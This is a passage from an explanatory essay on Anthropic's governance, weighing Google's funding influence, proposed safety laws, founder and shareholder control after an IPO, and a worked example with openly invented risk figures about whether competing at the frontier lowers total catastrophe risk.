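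Tallarita's 2023 proposal would make the source of Anthropic's money less important. If the law required every developer to pass the same independent test before releasing a powerful model, Google would gain little by pressing Anthropic to skip it, and Anthropic wouldn't fall behind by refusing. Two other law professors, Fan and Nguyen, suggest a smaller legal change, requiring AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. Anthropic already has one, but the committee has no role in its scaling policy, so a useful law would also have to specify what the committee can see and stop.

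### Have the founders and the public replaced Google as the main concern?

Mowshowitz thinks the founders are largely in charge of Anthropic. Public shareholders have little formal power, but they can make caution expensive by driving down the share price. If the price halved after a safety delay, Anthropic would have to give a new researcher twice as many shares to offer the same pay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to find out whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. That is a better test than reading the rules, because OpenAI's board also had clear authority and lost it after using it.

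It may be unclear who has authority over such decisions at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who interviewed Tallarita, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly leaves them to the board. Anthropic's scaling policy gives them to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the board can change that policy.

The founders can outvote everyone else, but they still need Google to supply next year's TPUs. That is the reply to those who now worry mainly about the founders. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) drew attention to both founder control and $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in the same prospectus.

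### Facts and acceptable risk

Many of these disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them. Internal messages could show whether Anthropic's managers give way to Google. Researchers could compare the safety work done at frontier labs with the work done outside them, and check how many of Anthropic's practices its rivals copied. Whether careful engineering can make advanced AI safe is also a factual question, though people may not learn the answer in time to use it.

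Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose that without Anthropic, other developers would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With Anthropic at the frontier, they copy some of its safeguards and their risk falls to 8%, but Anthropic's own models add 1%. The total is about 9%, so someone who cares only about the total would want Anthropic to take Google's money and compete. Another person might accept these invented figures and still object that Anthropic would be imposing a 1% risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it.

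If rivals copied less and their risk fell only to 9.5%, the total would rise to about 10.5%. Both people would then oppose the deal, the first because the evidence had changed their mind and the second for reasons that never depended on it.
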